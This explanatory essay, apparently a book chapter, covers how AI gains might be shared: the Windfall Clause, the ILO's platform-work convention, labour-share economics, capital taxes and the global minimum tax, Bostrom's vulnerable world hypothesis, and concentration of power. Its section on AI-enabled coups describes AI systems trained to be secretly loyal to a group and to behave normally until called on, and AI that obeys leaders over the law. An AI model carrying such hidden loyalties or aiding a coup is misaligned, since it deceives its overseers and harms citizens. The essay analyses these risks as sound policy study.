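A company could hide its profits with accounting tricks, or become so powerful that no court could make it pay. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend monitoring and careful contracts, but doubt that a clause alone could stop a company from deliberately breaking its commitments.

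Companies can also lawfully change their pledges. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, plus a right to more if the company's value rose enough. The non-profit may well earn more from this if OpenAI is merely very successful, but it gave up its claim to most of the gains in the extreme case, which the Windfall Clause was meant for.

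Governments also break promises, so Bostrom would spread his proposed company's data centres across several countries. If the United States took over the company, other governments could seize some of the data centres. This might deter a takeover in ordinary times, but the deterrent would be much weaker if American leaders believed that control of AI would decide a war.

Giving benefits in instalments works better than a single promise. Recipients keep following the safety rules to receive the next payment or renew their access, and the technology's owners keep providing benefits to retain the recipients' cooperation. The bargain fails if only one side needs the other. Poorer countries had this problem with the seabed Enterprise, a mining company that rich countries were supposed to finance but didn't. They have a better chance with AI if they control something its owners want, such as minerals,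 electricity, sites for data centres or large markets.

### Gains that local elites keep

Rulers sometimes steal foreign aid. The economists Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers studied World Bank payments to 22 countries that depended heavily on aid. They found that when the aid arrived, deposits in offshore tax havens rose by an amount equal to about 7.5% of it. This is a serious loss, but it suggests that most of the money wasn't diverted to such accounts.

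Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology can sometimes work around bad institutions, citing the benefits of mobile phones in poor countries. A trust could use the same phones to pay people directly rather than through a finance ministry. It would still need reliable identity records, and a government could block or tax the payments.

Computing power is harder than cash to send directly to individuals, because someone has to decide who uses the chips. A regional pool could accept applications from universities and clinics without their government's approval and publish how much computing time each one received, but governments hosting a pool might refuse those terms. A corrupt minister can steal a cash payment, but a repressive government could use the chips to monitor its critics. In countries with repressive governments, sending cash to people's phones is probably safer.

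## Workers and owners of capital, 1919 to 2026

### The International Labour Organization

The Treaty of Versailles created the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 so that countries could raise labour standards together. Russia had just had a revolution, workers were striking across Europe, and governments wanted to show that they could improve factory conditions peacefully. They also worried that a country that limited the working day to eight hours could lose orders to one that allowed twelve.

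Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote as individuals, so a worker delegate can vote against her own government. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Governments have only half, so even if they all agree, they need support from some employers or workers. If every employer votes no, nearly nine in ten of the other delegates have to vote yes.

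A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, but every member must put it before its lawmakers, normally within a year. Countries that ratify report regularly on how they apply it. A union, an employers' group or another government can complain, which may lead to a commission of inquiry. In the inspection formula, the ILO's chance of detecting a violation is fairly high, because unions report on their own workplaces, but the penalty is small. In 2000 the conference asked members to review their dealings with Myanmar because of forced labour there, the first time it had taken such a step. It lifted most of these measures in 2012, after the generals handed over to a nominally civilian government.

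The International Labour Organization's first convention, in 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Britain and the United States never ratified it, though most of their workers eventually got similar hours through bargaining and national law.

The newest one covers drivers, couriers and online workers who find jobs through an app. There may be as many as 435 million of them, according to a World Bank estimate in Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*. Software often sets their pay and assigns their jobs, and companies usually treat them as self-employed, which leaves them outside most labour law. In June 2025 the conference agreed on the standard's form, basic definitions and scope, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026). On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention 193 by 406 votes to 8,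 with 36 abstentions. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026).

The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) requires platforms to disclose their use of automated decisions and provide for a person to review them. A courier whose account an algorithm had closed could appeal to a human. Governments must also protect platform workers' safety and their right to bargain collectively, whether or not the law counts them as employees. A government may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers from the convention after consulting employers and unions.

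Unions wanted the law to presume that platform workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise, but the convention only requires governments to ensure that workers have the correct status, judging mainly by the facts of the work and the pay. Sources disagree about who the minimum wage covers. National Law Review's summary applies it to all platform workers, whereas Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) ties it to employment status. The text favours the second reading, since it defines pay as whatever national law or a contract gives a worker of that status. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* (2026) counts the broad scope as a win for workers but regrets how much labour groups had to concede. The head of the international employers' organisation praised the convention for letting each country decide who is an employee.

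The convention needs two ratifications to enter into force. No country seems to have ratified it by late November 2026, when the Nigerian Tribune's *ITUC-Africa, NLC, TUC, GIZ push for Nigeria’s ratification of ILO C193* described unions still campaigning for ratification. The ILO can agree on rules about how software manages people, but it has much less influence over whether companies employ people at all.

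### How income moves from work to capital

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. How the two shares change as machines accumulate depends mostly on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machinery per worker, s is 2. In the standard model,

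capital's income ÷ labour's income = starting ratio × k^((s − 1)/s),

where k is how many times capital per worker has multiplied. If capital starts with 35% of income, the starting ratio is 35 ÷ 65, or about 0.54. After a tenfold rise in capital per worker with s = 2, the ratio is 0.54 × √10, or about 1.7, which gives capital 63% of income. With s = 0.5 the ratio falls to 0.054 and capital's share to about 5%.

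| s | Capital's share after a tenfold rise | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| 1 | 35% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.25 | 46% | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 63% | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |

Wages rise in every row, even when capital takes most of the income. With s = 0.5, a tenfold rise in the number of machines cuts their owners' total income by nearly four-fifths, so investors would stop adding machines long before that point.

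Automation can do more harm than this, because it gives machines tasks that people used to do. In an economy where spending is split equally among 100 tasks and machines do 35 of them, capital earns 35% of income and workers earn 65%. If machines take over ten more tasks, the workers' share falls to 55%, and total output must rise by 65 ÷ 55 − 1, or about 18%, to keep wages from falling. A machine that is far cheaper than the workers it replaces may raise output that much. One that is only slightly cheaper, such as a supermarket's self-checkout, probably won't. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". New tasks for people, such as repairing the machines, push the labour share back up.

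### Evidence on s and on jobs

Most estimates of s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, from individual firms and industries are below 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) compared countries and put it at about 1.25, attributing roughly half of the worldwide fall in the labour share since the 1970s to cheaper equipment. Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 using data on American factories. Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected more than 3,000 estimates with an average of 0.9, and concluded that the average would be about 0.3 without publication bias and some doubtful methods.

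If s is below 1, the labour share should rise as machines accumulate. In American businesses it fell instead, from over 60% around 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Possible reasons include the shift of tasks to machines, the growth of very profitable companies with few workers, weaker unions, and the move of factories abroad. The estimates of s come from machines that mostly needed people to run them. An AI system that could do a whole job would be a much closer substitute for a worker, so past data may be of little use for predicting s.

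AI's effect on total employment so far looks small. Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations in Denmark, linking surveys on chatbot use to official records, and ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two on pay or hours. In the United States, Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of occupations wasn't changing much faster than it had after earlier technologies arrived.

The dispute is about young workers. In 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older people in the same jobs had mostly kept their positions. In an August 2026 update they put the gap at 19% but still found no widespread displacement. Because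 the gap is relative, it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. A 5% fall in employment in the exposed jobs and 17% growth in the others would produce the same gap.

Critics point out that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and that interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford economists reply that the gap persists when they compare workers within the same company in the same month, so a company-wide shock can't explain it. A shock to junior programmers alone still could, for example if companies moved entry-level work to India. The Danish results don't settle the question either, because a study that mostly follows people with jobs can miss people who weren't hired. AI seems likely to have affected entry-level hiring, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and data on one age group isn't strong evidence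 about the labour share.

### Steering technology or compensating workers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue that workers gain from a technology when it creates new tasks for them and when they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. In early English textile mills, output per worker grew for decades before wages rose much. In American car factories a century later, new machinery came with jobs for engineers, repairers and clerks, and unions won higher pay. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to fund research on tools that assist people, such as software that helps an electrician diagnose an unusual fault. They cite renewable energy as evidence that governments can redirect innovation.

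Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) presents the idea as a frontier of possible outcomes. A government can change who gets what by taxing and spending under the technology it has, or choose a technology that leads to a different distribution.

Left alone, companies may choose technologies that are bad for workers and even for total output. In their 2020 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz show that when workers have bargaining power, profit-seeking firms pick technologies that make workers easier to replace, even at some loss of efficiency. Companies also give too little weight to meaning, pride and companionship at work, because these have no price.

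Korinek and Stiglitz find that when machines can't easily replace workers (an elasticity of substitution, s, below 1), a planner who wants higher wages should improve machines rather than make workers faster. For example, a delivery company with a fixed number of vans needs fewer drivers if they become twice as fast, but better vans make each driver more valuable.

The choice between steering technology and compensating workers depends on how much income is lost when a government moves money from owners to workers. Suppose technology A produces 120, of which workers get 50 and owners 70, while technology B produces 110, of which workers get 65 and owners 45. If transfers are costless, a government should choose A and move 15 to workers, which leaves them with 65, as under B, and owners with 55. But if administration, tax avoidance and lost effort consume 40% of what the government takes,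 it must take 25 from owners to deliver 15, which leaves owners with 45, as under B. If more than 40% is lost, B gives owners more than A does when workers get 65 either way.

This changes once machines do almost everything. If A produces 200, with 10 for workers, and B produces 120, with 25 for workers and 95 for owners, then A with compensation for workers is better than B unless transfers lose more than 84% of the money. The 2026 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper has the same pattern in its formal model. In the model, steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. Its value grows at first as technology devalues labour, then falls past a threshold, after which the best policy relies increasingly on redistribution and on technologies that improve people's lives in other ways.

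Supporters of compensation can conclude that steering is at most a temporary measure. Supporters of steering reply that no country has tried to support most of its adults permanently through transfers, and that voters or governments might withdraw the payments. Korinek and Stiglitz share the worry about withdrawal. The main disagreement is political, because if people trust the payments to continue, the case for giving up output to preserve jobs depends mostly on the value of work itself.

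Catholic teaching holds that this value is considerable. Pope Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended private property but also workers' right to organise and to earn enough to live on. Pope Leo XIV, who chose his name partly because of that encyclical, signed his own, on AI and the human person, on its 135th anniversary, 15 May 2026 (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

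### Taxing capital

Tax systems already steer technology, often by accident. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% to 34% but equipment and software at only about 5%. If a worker costs $40,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same work costs $45,000, taxes of 25% on the wage and 5% on the machine raise those costs to $50,000 and $47,250. The employer then buys the machine, although it uses more of society's resources. Taxing the two more equally would reduce this distortion without requiring officials to judge which inventions are good.

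A robot tax goes further by deliberately penalising automation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue that such a tax makes sense while workers trained for routine jobs are still working, but should fall to zero once they retire, since younger people can choose other careers. Choosing another career may help little if AI spreads to those careers too. Tax officials would also have to define a robot, which is hard for a welding arm and harder for an accounting software update.

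Taxes on all capital income avoid the definition problem but may discourage investment. In the row of the table with s = 2, a government would have to take about 44% of capital income to restore workers' share of national income to its original 65%. If investors built fewer machines in response, both output and wages would be lower. Straub and Werning showed in 2020 that the best long-run tax on capital is often not zero, even in the models behind the zero-tax result that economists had taught for decades. Land and other things that nobody can make more of are easier targets because taxing them doesn't reduce their supply. Their owners could also collect much of the gain if machines made everything else cheap.

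Governments may have to find other sources of revenue. Income taxes and social contributions raise about half of the tax revenue in rich countries, mostly from wages. If workers' share of national income shrinks, so does this revenue, just as more people need help. A state that depended on a few companies for revenue might also have less reason to respond to its citizens.

### Public funds that own shares

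A government can also own part of the capital. Alaska has put some of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce overall employment, although part-time work increased. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

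Both funds began with oil money. A British fund that spent 3% of its value each year would need about £2.3 trillion, roughly three-quarters of a year's national output, to pay 70 million people £1,000 each annually. Few governments could save that much. Voluntary pledges such as the Windfall Clause would start a fund only if profits became enormous.

In 1976 the Swedish union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that unions would control. If a company's annual profits were 10% of its shares' value, the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. Business owners marched against the plan. The government introduced a much weaker version in 1983, and a later government abolished it in the early 1990s.

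Meidner's opponents cared less about the money than about who would control the companies. Norway's fund avoids most of this conflict by holding small stakes in thousands of companies, almost none of them Norwegian. Such a fund gives citizens income from AI but little influence over how companies use it. A fund with large stakes in a few AI companies would have that influence, but politicians might use it to do favours.

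### Bargaining over machines

In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast let employers bring in new cargo machinery and drop rules that required extra workers. In return, the employers paid about $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 ended with a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI or using AI-written text to reduce their credit or pay.

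Unlike most officials, unions know which tasks workers would gladly hand over and which make a job worth having. But they mostly protect people who already have jobs. The dock agreement benefited the men who were union members in 1960, while later generations found far fewer jobs on the waterfront. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, the people it harms won't yet belong to a union. High union wages can also give employers a stronger reason to automate.

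Some countries give workers seats on company boards. In Germany, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared firms that were required to have worker representatives with similar firms that weren't. The firms with representatives invested more in equipment and paid about the same wages. Board seats therefore don't seem to deter investors, but they didn't shift much income to workers either.

### Why several remedies need other countries

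A government can run a share fund alone, but a tax on capital is harder because capital moves. Let two countries each have $100 billion in company profits and choose a tax rate of 25% or 15%. If only one cuts its rate, 80% of the other's profits move there, at least on paper. The revenues in billions of dollars (A's first) are:

| | B taxes at 25% | B taxes at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| **A taxes at 25%** | 25, 25 | 5, 27 |
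| **A taxes at 15%** | 27, 5 | 15, 15 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and both countries end up with 15 instead of 25. A robot tax has a similar problem, since a car maker could move its factory abroad. Steering by research grants does too, because companies can import labour-replacing software that another country paid to develop.

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million would pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a German company reports $100 million of profit in a tax haven that charges 5%, the haven gets $5 million and Germany can collect the other $10 million. The haven can claim that $10 million first by adding its own top-up tax. If the company's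 home country hasn't joined, other countries where it operates can collect the difference.

A government that stayed out of the 15% minimum tax would only let other governments collect the revenue, so cutting rates below that level no longer attracted much profit. No treaty organisation had to punish anyone. The ozone treaty's trade limits worked on the same principle.

The United States never adopted these rules, and in January 2025 President Trump rejected the agreement. Congress then considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other G7 members, all rich democracies, agreed to exempt corporate groups with an American parent, and Congress dropped the threatened tax. The 147 countries and jurisdictions in the wider talks accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward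 on global minimum tax package* (2026). The exemption covers both the home country's top-up and collection by third countries. The justification was that American tax law is already strict enough, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains.

American groups make up nearly a quarter of the companies covered by the rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power*, and they include most of the leading AI developers. They still owe tax under the old rules for 2024 and 2025. American law also taxes their foreign profits, but it combines their profits and taxes across countries, so a high tax bill in France can offset a low one in a tax haven.

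Part of the global minimum tax survives. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes a trade in which other countries got a renewed commitment that domestic top-up taxes come first. A country where an American AI company reports profits can therefore still raise the company's tax to 15%. But if that country tries to attract the company with a low rate, no other country can collect the difference under the agreed rules. This partly restores the incentive for countries to undercut each other's rates for the AI companies that matter most here. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result flawed but better than abandoning the minimum tax.

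The minimum tax shows that a large group of countries can agree on taxing capital, but also that one powerful country can exempt its own companies within a few months. Its 15% floor is also far below the 44% in the earlier example. Paying workers their old share of income would require much closer cooperation than the minimum tax did, and governments have just failed to sustain that.

### The case against steering and global rules

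Officials can misjudge what a technology will do to jobs. The economist James Bessen found slightly more bank tellers in the United States in 2010 than in 1980, although cash machines had looked likely to eliminate them in the 1980s. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more. A tax on cash machines would have protected no jobs and might have eliminated some. Part of the difficulty, according to Korinek and Stiglitz, is that whether progress creates work in an industry depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, which planners would have to estimate in advance.

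Technology that helps one group of workers can hurt another. Korinek and Stiglitz give satellite navigation as an example of a labour-friendly tool because it lets people with little knowledge of a city work as drivers. It also reduced the value of the street knowledge that London taxi drivers had spent years acquiring.

If steering lowered growth from 2% to 1.8% a year, output after 30 years would be about 6% lower. Workers would break even only if steering also raised their share, say from 55% of income to a little over 58%. That is possible, but a modest gain in their share wouldn't justify a large loss of growth. Companies with an interest in rapid automation often make this argument, but that isn't a reason to dismiss it.

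Many economists think national policy is enough. Denmark and Sweden combine open trade with generous support for people who lose their jobs, and no world body required them to. Dani Rodrik has argued that bad labour and social policies mostly hurt the country that adopts them, so its voters already have a reason to correct them. Tax competition has also done less damage than in the small example. Average company tax rates in rich countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in the early 2020s, yet revenue from these taxes held up fairly well as a share of output, partly because profits grew. Governments can also tax sales, and companies can't avoid those taxes by moving their profits to a haven.

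This argument is strong for large, rich countries. The United States, for example, could tax its AI companies and support its workers without any other country's permission. The argument is weaker for a country such as the Philippines, where well over a million people work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. If software from California replaces them, the Philippine government has no AI company to tax. It could tax purchases of the software, but local businesses would bear part of that tax, and foreign companies that closed their Philippine call centres would pay nothing.

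## Who would hold power over citizens

An international body strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere might also be strong enough to rule people who never chose it. Without such a body, a few companies or national leaders might use AI to gain the same kind of power. The dangers are connected because machines that let a world authority watch everyone would also let a national ruler do so.

### One authority for the whole world

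The philosopher Immanuel Kant wanted to end war but opposed merging all countries into one state. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary federation of free states with no power to coerce its members.

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes how nuclear weapons led the American thinkers Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, neither of them a natural idealist, to conclude around 1960 that a world state had become logically necessary. They couldn't see how to create one, since the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it.

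Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the broader term "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and could leave people as free as a liberal state does. Its advantage is that it could end arms races, which rival governments struggle to do.

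The main danger is that a bad singleton, or single world authority, would have no rivals. When rulers ruin a country today, other countries may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to neighbours that do better. Bostrom notes that people under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and that surveillance might let it last forever. Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable. Elections might not be enough protection, though, because no outside government could object if the state's leaders cancelled one. Kant expected a world despotism to fall apart because it would be too big to govern, but AI that can watch billions of people at once makes that less likely.

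### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave a reason to want such an authority anyway. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

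His main example is an imaginary atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery, whereas real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A government could ban physics, but some students would work out why. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Before long, hundreds of angry or deluded people would each destroy a city.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably settles the gravest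 disputes between governments. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | His example | Why disaster follows | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few destructive people can act alone | Near-perfect policing everywhere |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Governments gain by attacking first | A global authority that can stop them |
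| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people each gain by doing slight harm | Rules that every country has to enforce |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Everyone wrongly thinks it is safe | More study first, if nobody else rushes ahead |

He lists AI among the technologies that might produce a type 2a vulnerability.

Bostrom considers four general remedies. One is to halt technological development, which would be ruinous, although researchers could avoid particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. Another is to change people's motives, but this would do little against weapons that are easy to make. Nobody knows how many people willing to use such weapons it would take to devastate civilisation, so halving the number of willing people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. For example, if the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere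 across four powers of ten, halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster in only log₁₀(2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5%, of cases.

That leaves preventive policing inside countries and strong global governance between them. The policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80, and police who stopped 99.9% would still miss eight.

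Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. The system would cost $140 per person per year, just under 1% of world output. Every country would need something like it, so a government that refused, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone else. He therefore thinks some vulnerabilities would need both policing and global governance.

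He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build the system. He says his argument is one consideration among many, and that a pernicious ideology might capture a world government and never allow experiments with alternatives. But he doubts that people could wait for a black ball to appear before acting, since a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might last only days. One option is to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he concedes this would make oppression more likely.

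### Would the cure be worse?

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a forum post of self-described quick thoughts, opposes worldwide surveillance, partly because it could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes the stronger claim that empowering a global government would probably increase the total risk to humanity's survival. The danger both describe has a long record. In the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of people under their own rule, far more than terrorists did.

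Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation over a century from 10% to 2% but created a 10% chance of lasting tyranny. It would be worthwhile only if devastation were at least 1.25 times as bad as tyranny. If surveillance instead cut the risk from 3% to 1%, with the same chance of tyranny, devastation would have to be at least five times as bad. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the hypothesis is not enough to decide whether to build the system.

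Policing on this scale would also harm innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after attacks had ruined a few major cities, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people.

Surveillance might even create more plotters. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some people to want civilisation destroyed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example isn't evidence of how common such people are. But if oppression doubled their number, police would have to halve the share they missed to keep the risk the same.

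Ćirković also thinks researchers could map possible technologies in advance and identify which are likely to be dangerous. Governments could then prevent the development of the worst ones instead of watching everyone who might develop them. This would threaten liberty less than the Panopticon, but attackers could also use the map to find dangerous technologies.

### Restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues for an alternative to both rival states and a world state. He calls it "negarchy", an arrangement in which governments restrain one another and nobody rules them all. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security now requires a mutually restraining world government. He reasons that states build armies against foreign enemies and can then turn them on their own citizens. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could deny it that kind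 of army from the start. One possible design would give an international agency part of the launch codes for national nuclear weapons, so that neither the agency nor a government could fire them alone.

Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, objects that undemocratic nuclear powers would see this arrangement as, in effect, American rule. He notes that in 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating wasn't good enough. He concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could solve the nuclear problem. But he accepts that countries would reject a world state dominated by one country, so his plan faces much the same obstacle.

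*The Philadelphian system* (2009) uses the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as an example of negarchy. The states kept their militias, and the federal army was small, with about 16,000 men in 1860 in a country of 31 million people. A president who wanted a large force needed states to provide it and men willing to serve.

The Union ended in civil war, and while it lasted, its restraints kept the federal government from interfering with slavery in the Southern states, where slaveholders held nearly four million people in 1860. Limiting what governments can do to one another may also leave each one freer to mistreat the people it rules.

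The Union also relied on the government's need for ordinary people to fight its wars. If machines could do the fighting, a president wouldn't have to persuade the states or recruit anyone.

### Why rulers have needed people

A ruler who wants to use force against citizens needs soldiers to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

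Rulers also need officials, who can delay orders, refuse them or warn the victims. In 1943 a German official in occupied Denmark, Georg Duckwitz, leaked the plan to arrest the country's Jews. Most Danish police wouldn't help with the arrests, and more than 7,000 Jews escaped to Sweden.

Citizens also have influence because governments depend on their taxes. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, but in 1640 he had to summon it because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. Modern governments pay for schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax.

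AI could weaken a government's need for its citizens as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Armed drones could replace soldiers, and software could read the files that officials now read. If AI did most of the work, the labour share would fall and a government could collect most of its revenue from a few companies. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes early versions of some of these changes. Governments already use AI to check medical insurance claims for fraud, and they can use it to watch people more closely and aim propaganda at individuals.

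Seizing power would be easier if it took fewer people. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each is 80% likely to go along. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If machines replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

### Coups with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to a person or group and to behave normally until they need its help. A few people at an AI company or in a government could keep for themselves the systems that are best at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

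Under one proposal, developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders test the systems for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and several institutions would have access to the most powerful systems.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI for high-stakes work, because organisations must first learn to trust it. That would give legislatures and courts time to adapt, so the argument also applies to coups, though the paper doesn't focus on them. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies in the name of safety concentrates power.

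Slow adoption would probably make a sudden coup less likely, but armies at war sometimes adopt new weapons much faster than hospitals adopt new software, and a coup may need only a few military units. Following the advice to spread access would increase the risk of leaks, since each extra institution with a powerful hacking system is another place from which it could leak. Training AI to refuse unlawful orders raises the problem of who decides what is lawful when a president and a court disagree.

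### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. Companies, governments and culture serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers, customers, voters and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people would lose wages first, then political influence, because rich companies could lobby for rules that suit them. Those rules would speed up automation. A government that refused to automate would fall behind its rivals, so each step could look sensible even to people who disliked the result.

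Critics reply that people who still vote and own property could use AI to protect themselves. An AI adviser that worked faithfully for a pensioner could read proposed laws for her, spot one that would hurt her, and help her organise against it. On this view, gradual disempowerment would happen only if AI didn't do what its users wanted or if people failed to act together, and better advice should make the second less likely.

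Good advisers can help citizens whose votes count, but they can't restore bargaining power that citizens have lost. If machines keep producing while a million workers strike, better organisation won't help the workers much. The outcome depends on whether voters use their power to secure income and legal rights while employers still need their work.

Drago and Laine (2025) describe an "intelligence curse," a version of the mechanism driven more by self-interest. They compare AI to oil. Rulers who get their money from oil don't need productive citizens, so they have less reason to educate or listen to them. Once most of the money comes from AI, governments and companies would have the same weak incentives toward nearly everyone. Drago and Laine recommend technologies that protect against AI disasters without central control, tools that make ordinary people more useful, and stronger democratic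 institutions.

Norway, the usual counterexample, stayed a democracy after oil made it rich. But it had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, so it mainly shows that strong institutions already in place can survive such wealth.

The wider evidence on oil is mixed. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took most of the profits from foreign companies.

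If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government would have to tax them, and they could bargain over how much they pay. Rulers might then listen to a few executives more than to millions of voters. In one respect the oil comparison may understate the danger, since an oil-rich dictator still needs people to fly his planes and guard his palace, and AI might do those jobs.

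### From governments to companies

allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres said at the Bridgetown summit in November that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He said that power used to shift from one country to another but was now moving from states to a small number of companies and people. In September, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), he had also warned about power passing from humans to machines.

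It is too early to call this the biggest transfer of power in history, because companies have held much more direct power over people before. The East India Company had more than 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858, a year after a major rebellion. AI companies can't conscript or imprison anyone, and their home governments could still regulate them or take them over. That offers little reassurance to countries where none of these companies are based. Guterres also said that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

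Srivastava and Bullock expect states and technology companies to cooperate and compete at the same time, rather than companies replacing states. India, for example, has declared that it must have its own "sovereign AI", yet the American company Nvidia promotes its chips as essential to that goal. A government can gain power over its citizens by using AI while becoming more dependent on a foreign supplier.

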